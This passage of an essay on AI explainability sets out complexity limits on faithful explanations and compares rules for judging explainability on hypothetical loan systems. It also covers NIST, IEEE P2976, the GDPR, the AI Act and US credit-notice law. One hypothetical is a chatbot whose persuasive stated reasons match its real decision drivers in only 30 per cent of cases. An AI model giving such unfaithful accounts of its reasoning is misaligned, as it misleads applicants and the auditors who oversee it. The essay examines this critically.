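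- C(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. It measures the complexity of the environment.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

The same inequality holds for averages over all the cases that the system meets.

The proof builds a program from the explanation e. Anyone who has e can work out how likely each output is, and can therefore design a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y is about −log Q(y | x) bits long. Together, e and the codeword form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program, apart from some overhead. The logarithmic term and the constant cover this overhead, which includes marking where the explanation ends.

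Suppose a system draws detailed images on request, and the shortest program that produces the right image for one request is 10 million bits long. The system performs well, with a penalty of 1 million bits. If the constant is small enough to ignore, a completely faithful explanation of its response to this request needs about 9 million bits, since the logarithmic term adds fewer than 50. At 7 bits per character and 4.6 characters per word, that is about 280,000 words. A person would need nearly 20 hours to read it at the average speed Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words per minute. For a much worse system, with a penalty of 9.9 million bits, the inequality would allow an explanation of about 3,100 words, which takes 13 minutes to read.

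### Why length stands in for interpretability

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses the length of an explanation instead. A short explanation can still be baffling, but people cannot understand one that is too long to read or remember. Proving that no short explanation exists therefore also proves that no interpretable one exists.

Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, usually takes up 16 billion bits, so reading its parameters would take four years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

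Some long texts are easy to understand because they are repetitive, such as "01" written a million times. Suzuki and Wang reply that a one-line program could replace such a text, and the inequality rules out short replacements too.

People can also use a long document without reading all of it, as they do with a dictionary. If each question in a tree with 16,384 endpoints took 20 characters, the whole tree would run to about 70,000 words, but Ruth would need to read only the 14 questions on her path. But looking up the relevant part does not always help. In the image example, the explanation of a single response is 280,000 words long.

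### Single decisions and chance

The limit is weak when outputs are short. A program can always produce y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. Since the bank's decision is either "lend" or "refuse", the inequality puts no useful limit on an explanation of its decision to refuse Ruth. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the single word "refuse" is a completely faithful explanation of that decision because it is enough to reconstruct the output, even though Ruth can't learn from it why the bank refused her.

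The limit can still apply to the loan model as a whole if a list of a million applications counts as a single input and the list of right decisions as a single output. But complexity that comes from chance does not make an explanation longer. A list of a million coin tosses has no short description, yet "heads and tails are equally likely" completely explains the best possible system for predicting them. That system has a penalty of a million bits, which accounts for all the complexity. Much of the complexity in lending may also come from chance, because repayment depends partly on events such as illness.

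A long explanation is therefore unavoidable only when a system reliably produces outputs that no short program could. Suzuki and Wang prove that such cases are possible by giving an example in which only one output ever occurs and it has no short description. They cannot measure how common such cases are, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. They hypothesize that language is complex enough to be such a case, because computers wrote poorly until large language models arrived. Such complexity is plausible for a chatbot that has to cover millions of subjects, but less obvious for a loan model with five inputs.

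### Partial fidelity

The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial fidelity to future work. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies how the complexity of an explanation depends on the error that people will accept. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like the model f, and κ(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ, then

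κ(0) = K(f)

An explanation with no error has to be as complex as the model. Allowing more error never makes the shortest explanation longer, but how much shorter it gets depends on the model.

Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model is wrong for at least one input. One mistake in a billion applications would satisfy this theorem, so it does not show that readable explanations must often be wrong.

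Rao's stronger result, about random functions that answer yes or no, is wrong as stated. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But storing the answers for 90 per cent of the inputs and guessing "no" for the rest would make the table 10 per cent shorter and produce errors for only about 5 per cent of inputs. Rao's argument does work for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the table, but it applies to random functions, and a useful loan model is far from random.

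The size of an explanation also depends on the number of features. For models whose scores change gradually, Rao builds an explanation by dividing the inputs into a grid and stating one score for each cell. With ten intervals per feature, the grid has 100,000 cells for a model with five features and 10 billion for a model with ten. A grid of this size is enough for any such model, but many models have much simpler explanations.

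An explanation can also be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some inputs, such as loans between 30 and 40 per cent of Ruth's income, where the bank's score rises in a straight line.

These results allow many useful explanations, but not perfect ones. If explainability required complete fidelity and full understanding, no capable system in a sufficiently complex setting would be explainable, and no new method could change that. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete.

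### Meeting a goal well enough

Software engineers have long worked with goals that no system meets perfectly. Chung, Nixon and colleagues describe a method for handling such goals in *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of their book *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*. They call goals such as security and good performance "softgoals", because meeting them is often a matter of degree. Engineers using the method ask whether a design meets each goal sufficiently. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach "satisficing", which means looking for a solution that is good enough, even if it is not the best.

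Their main example is a system for credit card accounts. The developer divides the goal of secure accounts into integrity, confidentiality and availability, all three of which the system needs. Checking who may see an account helps to keep it confidential and accurate, but slows the system down. The developer decides that an optimised check will not slow it much, records this reason and keeps the check. Asking customers for extra identification would make the system less user-friendly, so the developer rejects this and compares signatures instead.

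An engineer could break explainability down into fidelity and understanding in the same way. The system would need both, as in the looser reading of the necessity claim, but neither in full. The method gives no figure for "good enough", so the developer has to judge that from the organisation's priorities and workload, and may judge differently when these change.

Explainability also affects a system's other goals. Chazette and colleagues' catalogue, which builds on a list by Chung and colleagues, covers 57 qualities that explainability can affect. It lists only harmful effects for seven of them, including development cost, trade secrets and the ability to respond in real time. For instance, if lending regulations change, developers may have to update the part of the software that produces explanations.

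Other qualities can benefit or suffer:

- Explanations can help developers improve a model's accuracy, but a model that is simple enough to explain itself may predict less well.
- Explanations can help people understand a system's security, but they can also tell attackers how to game it.
- People can discover from an explanation that a model relies on sensitive information, which developers can then remove, but the explanation may itself reveal private information.
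- A person who understands a recommendation may make a better decision, but explanations can also lead people to agree with a wrong suggestion.

The catalogue lists effects that researchers and experts have described, but does not measure how large or common they are. Those effects still suggest that some of Emamirad and colleagues' properties can conflict. If the bank published its whole model, the model would be more transparent, but it would deserve less reliance because fraudsters could design applications that it would accept. A bank might therefore have good reason not to make its model fully transparent, even when it could.

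### Four rules for three loan systems

Even if everyone agreed on the properties, they would need a rule for turning them into a verdict:

- Under an all-or-nothing rule, a system is explainable only if it has every property in full.
- Under a threshold rule, each property has to reach a set minimum.
- Under a degree rule, systems are more or less explainable, with no cut-off.
- Under a purpose rule, a system is explainable to a stated group for a stated purpose. Typical members of the group must be able to achieve that purpose with an explanation that someone can give them.

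Published definitions sometimes mix these rules. The revised definition by Leue and colleagues is all-or-nothing about correctness but not about understanding. They also cite a proposal by Bersani and colleagues for increasing levels of explainability and a way to measure it, which is closer to a degree rule.

Suppose three banks use different systems, each with only one available explanation, and the required properties are fidelity and understanding. The banks measure understanding by the share of test readers who can correctly describe the explanation's account of how the bank decides.

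- One bank uses a decision tree with 16,384 endpoints. The tree is its own explanation, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but only 10 per cent of readers can describe its overall policy.
- Another uses a black box with a short surrogate tree. The surrogate's fidelity is 92 per cent, and 85 per cent of readers can describe it. However, it would lend to 80 of every 100 applicants whom the black box refuses.
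- The last uses a chatbot that decides on loans and gives persuasive reasons, which 95 per cent of readers can describe. The reasons match what drove the decision in only 30 per cent of cases.

The table uses thresholds of 90 per cent for fidelity and 80 per cent for understanding. For the degree rule, it averages the two scores.

| Rule | Very deep tree | Black box with surrogate | Persuasive chatbot |
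|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Not explainable | Not explainable | Not explainable |
| Threshold | Not explainable | Explainable | Not explainable |
| Degree | 55% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| Purpose: Ruth wants to know why the bank refused her | Explainable | Not explainable | Not explainable |
| Purpose: the auditor wants a rough idea of whom the bank accepts | Not explainable | Explainable | Not explainable |

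The all-or-nothing rule puts the deep tree in the same class as the chatbot. This seems wrong, because Ruth could trace her refusal through the tree in a minute, while the chatbot would probably mislead her. A regulator might want this rule where any misunderstanding would be disastrous. But in a sufficiently complex setting the rule would exclude every capable system, so banning those systems openly would be more honest.

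Under the threshold rule, the black box passes even though its surrogate is wrong about four out of five refusals, and the tree fails even though every applicant can follow it. Raising the fidelity threshold to 95 per cent would exclude the surrogate, but the auditor would then lose a useful summary of whom the bank accepts. Thresholds are still useful because a bank and its supplier can write them into a contract and check whether the system meets them.

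The degree rule avoids a sharp line between 89.9 and 90.1 per cent, but it ranks the chatbot above the deep tree because the chatbot's persuasive wording makes up for its false reasons. Other simple ways of combining the scores also rank the chatbot higher. Multiplying them gives the chatbot 28.5 per cent and the tree 10 per cent, and using the lower of the two scores gives them 30 and 10 per cent. Reporting fidelity and understanding separately would be more informative, but the bank would then have no overall verdict on either system.

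The purpose rule gives the most sensible verdicts of the four. Ruth can try other branches of the deep tree to see what would have led to a loan, but the auditor cannot take in the whole tree. The surrogate helps the auditor but would mislead most refused applicants.

This rule has drawbacks too. A buyer who asks whether the deep tree is explainable gets two answers. The rule also still needs thresholds, such as the share of people who must succeed, although the purpose now determines what they apply to. Ruth needs high fidelity for refusals, while the auditor's rough summary may be acceptable even if it is wrong about some of them.

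A company could also choose a purpose that suits it, such as reassuring applicants, and the chatbot's explanations may do that very well. To prevent this, the rule has to require that an explanation achieve its purpose by helping people understand the system, and that it meet the minimum standard of fidelity.

If an engineer ran the chatbot again with altered applications and could tell Ruth that it would reliably have lent her 8,000, it would become explainable to her for the purpose of reapplying, even though the chatbot itself had not changed.

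## How standards and laws decide what counts as explained

Someone has to decide what purpose an explanation must serve and how well. Where a law applies, the bank cannot decide this alone. If it lends in Europe or the United States, it may owe Ruth an explanation that meets an official test, and a letter that passes in one place can fail in the other.

### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, has proposed four principles for AI systems that are meant or required to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them roughly as follows:

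- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the process that led to it.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

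The first principle is that a system has to supply an explanation to be considered explainable, but this is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". The partly false letter to Ruth and the printout of the bank's model therefore both meet the principle. Even a letter with only false reasons would seem to meet it, because it would still offer reasoning related to the refusal. A model that returned 0.41 without any reasons would not meet it.

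It is less clear whether a system that breaks one of the other three principles is not explainable, or is explainable but has bad explanations. Phillips and colleagues give some support to both readings. They call all four principles "fundamental properties for explainable AI systems", which sounds like a definition. But they also describe the last three as properties of the explanations, and they deliberately define "explanation" broadly, leaving quality to the later principles.

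The second reading fits the text better. Under it, NIST's proposal contradicts even the looser version of the necessity claim, because a system could be explainable even if its explanations were both false and unintelligible. If all four principles define explainability, the looser version holds, because a system's explanations would have to be both accurate and understandable. Anyone who cites NIST in support of the claim therefore has to say which reading they mean.

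Neither reading requires perfect fidelity. Phillips and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out detail that its audience doesn't need, and give the example of an American weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert doesn't explain why forecasters expect a tornado, so it might score badly on some measures of accuracy, but a longer message would be worse for people who have to take shelter.

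The principle of knowledge limits differs from the others because a system can break it even when its explanations are faultless. In NIST's example, a system that identifies birds receives a photograph of an apple and replies that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a bird but is too blurry, the system says so instead of guessing the species. Phillips and colleagues count the reply about the apple as both an answer and an explanation. But suppose the bank built its model from the records of salaried employees, and the model scores a self-employed applicant anyway. The engineer can still explain the score clearly and accurately, even though the model should not have produced one.

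This is the closest NIST's four principles come to requiring trustworthiness, but they still don't come very close. The bail model that relied on race could satisfy all four. It came with its own complete rules, the law students understood them, and nothing suggests that anyone used it on cases it was not designed for. Phillips and colleagues list fairness, reliability, transparency and explainability as separate characteristics that people have proposed for trustworthy AI.

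### An IEEE standard in preparation

NIST's principles are guidance, and nobody certifies systems against them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, is working on more definite criteria. Its *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (P2976) is supposed to set out mandatory and optional requirements that a method or system must satisfy to be "recognized as explainable". It will also have two grades, one for partially explainable systems and another for "fully or strongly explainable" ones.

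The project is years behind its original schedule. IEEE first authorised it in February 2021. The application, *Standard for XAI* (2021), gave January 2024 as the expected date for a first ballot on a draft. The first authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2025, and IEEE approved a new one on 4 November 2025. In June 2026, IEEE still listed P2976 as an active project, and the working group had no approved standard.

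According to the application, the engineers wanted a standard because numerous products claimed to offer explainable AI, but there was no common method for classifying them. IEEE's guide to explainable AI, approved in February 2024, describes the available methods, where each one applies and how to evaluate them. A buyer could not use the guide to check a supplier's claim that a loan model is explainable, which P2976 is meant to make possible.

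A system's grade would depend on which requirements turn out to be mandatory. If the standard made fidelity and understanding mandatory and transparency optional, the bank's black box might earn the lower grade if its surrogate were good enough, and a short decision tree might earn the higher one. If transparency were mandatory, the black box would get no grade. Either way, the standard would govern only how a supplier may label a system.

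### What a refused customer in Austria could demand

Courts judge explanations that companies have already given. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It did so because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score, but this suggested that her credit was very good, according to the Vienna court that heard the case. The information she received apparently did not describe the assessment that had lost her the contract.

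The Vienna court asked an expert what the company ought to disclose. The expert's minimum list included:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

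The Vienna court then referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough for this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The purpose of the right is to help people contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, as the GDPR allows. The judges thought that nobody could do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. They also ruled that a company must explain its model even if the model's complexity makes that hard.

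Under the ruling, a bank that sent Ruth the printout would therefore not have met its duty, even though Erasmus and colleagues would accept the printout as an explanation of her refusal. The partly false letter fails for the opposite reason. Ruth can read it easily, but it does not describe the procedure the bank actually applied, because the model did not hold her long credit history against her.

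The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An example is "Had you asked for 8,000, we would have lent." The national court has to decide whether such a statement is enough in a given case.

A counterfactual alone would not reveal a mistake in Ruth's file, but other parts of the ruling would help her find one. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the bank used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the bank used them. She has a separate right to see the data and check that they are correct.

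Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. They did not order the company to publish its method. They also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

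This is close to an arrangement in which an auditor inspects the bank's model in confidence and applicants receive only the reasons. Under the ruling, the authority's job is to balance interests, not to certify that the explanation is true. But an official who can see the real method is much better placed than CK to notice if the explanation describes a different one.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

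The rights that CK relied on cover decisions based solely on automated processing. The bank's decision to reject Ruth qualifies because the bank turns down everyone with a score above 0.30. If a loan officer looked at the score and then made a real decision, Ruth might have to rely on the EU's AI Act instead.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk in *Article 86*, lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for assessing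 people's creditworthiness. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover those.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

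The article does not explicitly require the explanation to be accurate. BEUC argues that the ruling in CK's case should guide its interpretation, because both concern a right to an explanation and both use the word "meaningful". If courts agree, the explanation will have to describe what actually happened. This seems the natural reading anyway, since inventing the main elements of a decision does not explain them. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, likewise treat faithfulness as essential for every use of explanations under the Act, and regard an unfaithful explanation as useless at best.

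BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human supervision, so it evidently expects untrustworthy systems to be explainable too.

Krutský and colleagues report a dispute about whether the Act requires companies to use the technical methods of explainable AI at all. The wording of Article 86 leaves room for doubt. If the model's score had counted for little and the bank had refused Ruth mainly because she had just changed jobs, a loan officer could perhaps tell her so without using SHAP. But if the officer had simply followed the score, it is hard to see how the bank could state the main elements of the decision without knowing what had determined the score.

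It is also uncertain when Ruth could use this right. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, these rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the law firm Cobalt confirms that this covers creditworthiness assessment. But the postponement applies to three sections of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86 is in the ninth, and the amendment does not change its date.

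Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027, so no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 before then. The amended text does not settle the point.

Banks with older models may have a better defence. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) Read literally, this exemption also covers Article 86. A private bank that keeps its model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act, although it would still owe one under the GDPR for decisions that the model makes alone.

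### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 required American lenders to explain credit refusals. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, a lender must be able to tell the applicant the specific "principal reasons" for the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the demand for accuracy to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason.

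This wording settles some cases that a fidelity score leaves open. A notice based on the surrogate tree that checked only for renting would break the rule, because the model never scored renting. A letter that left out the branch manager's note would also break it if the note was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the rest of the letter was accurate.

The duty is otherwise light, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Amount of loan relative to income" and "length of employment" could be enough, even though Ruth would not learn from them how much less to ask for. The official interpretation also does not require any one method of choosing the reasons. As two examples, it allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants.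 These methods can produce different reasons for the same person, so a lender has some freedom in choosing reasons before accuracy becomes an issue.

The law's purposes go further than its minimum requirements. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct errors. The first purpose depends on fidelity, because the notice would not deter a lender that could give a harmless reason in place of the real one.

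In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In 2023 it issued another circular on the notices that give these reasons. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. A new rule in April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results alone. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither change affected the statute's requirements or the official interpretation that demands accurate reasons. Nothing in the remaining text exempts a lender because its model is complicated.

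### What each test requires

The table leaves out P2976, whose requirements IEEE has yet to settle.

| Test | Fidelity | Transparency | Understanding | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, first principle only | No | No | No | No |
| NIST, all four principles | Yes, in as much detail as the audience needs | No | Yes, by the intended recipients | Only in part, through knowledge limits |
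| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Yes, to the procedure actually applied | No, and a formula alone is not enough | Yes, by the person affected | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not stated, but probably implied | No | Yes, through "clear and meaningful" | No |
| US credit notices | Yes, to the factors actually scored | No | Not stated, but part of the purpose | No |

An accurate letter refusing Ruth a loan could pass either the European or the American test and fail the other. If the letter said only "Had you asked for 8,000, we would have lent", a European court might accept it. It would fail in the United States if Ruth's short time in the job was also a principal reason for the refusal, because the letter does not mention it. A letter that listed only "amount of loan relative to income" and "length of employment" could satisfy Regulation B, but a European court might well find that it tells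 Ruth too little about how the bank used her data.

The three legal tests also differ from the necessity claim because they concern whether a lender has given a person an adequate explanation, not whether the lender's system is explainable. A bank that used the two-question tree would have about as explainable a system as anyone could build, but it would still break the law if it sent refused applicants no reasons.

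The law indirectly affects which systems a bank can choose. A bank cannot state the factors its model actually scored, or the procedure it actually applied, unless it can find them out. It therefore needs a system whose individual refusals can be explained, in roughly Bohlender and Köhl's sense, by some available means, such as an engineer with the right software.

This kind of explainability is narrow, because an auditor may read many letters that comply with the law and still learn little about how the model treats applicants in general.
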